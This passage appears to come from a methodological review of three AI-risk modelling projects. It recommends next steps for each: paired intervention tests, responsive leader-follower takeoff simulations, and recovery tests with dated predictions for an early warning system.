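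The missing checks don't matter equally for all three. Eicher and Gan mainly explore what follows from stated assumptions, so neither needs registered predictions until someone uses the results as forecasts. For Eicher, the most useful next step would be to test the interventions in pairs and let harm affect reproduction. For Gan, it would be to rebuild the takeoff simulations so that the follower responds to the leader's choices instead of following a fixed path. EleutherAI hopes to contribute to an early warning system, which would have to work on real audit data, so it has the most to gain from a recovery test and from putting dates on its predictions.
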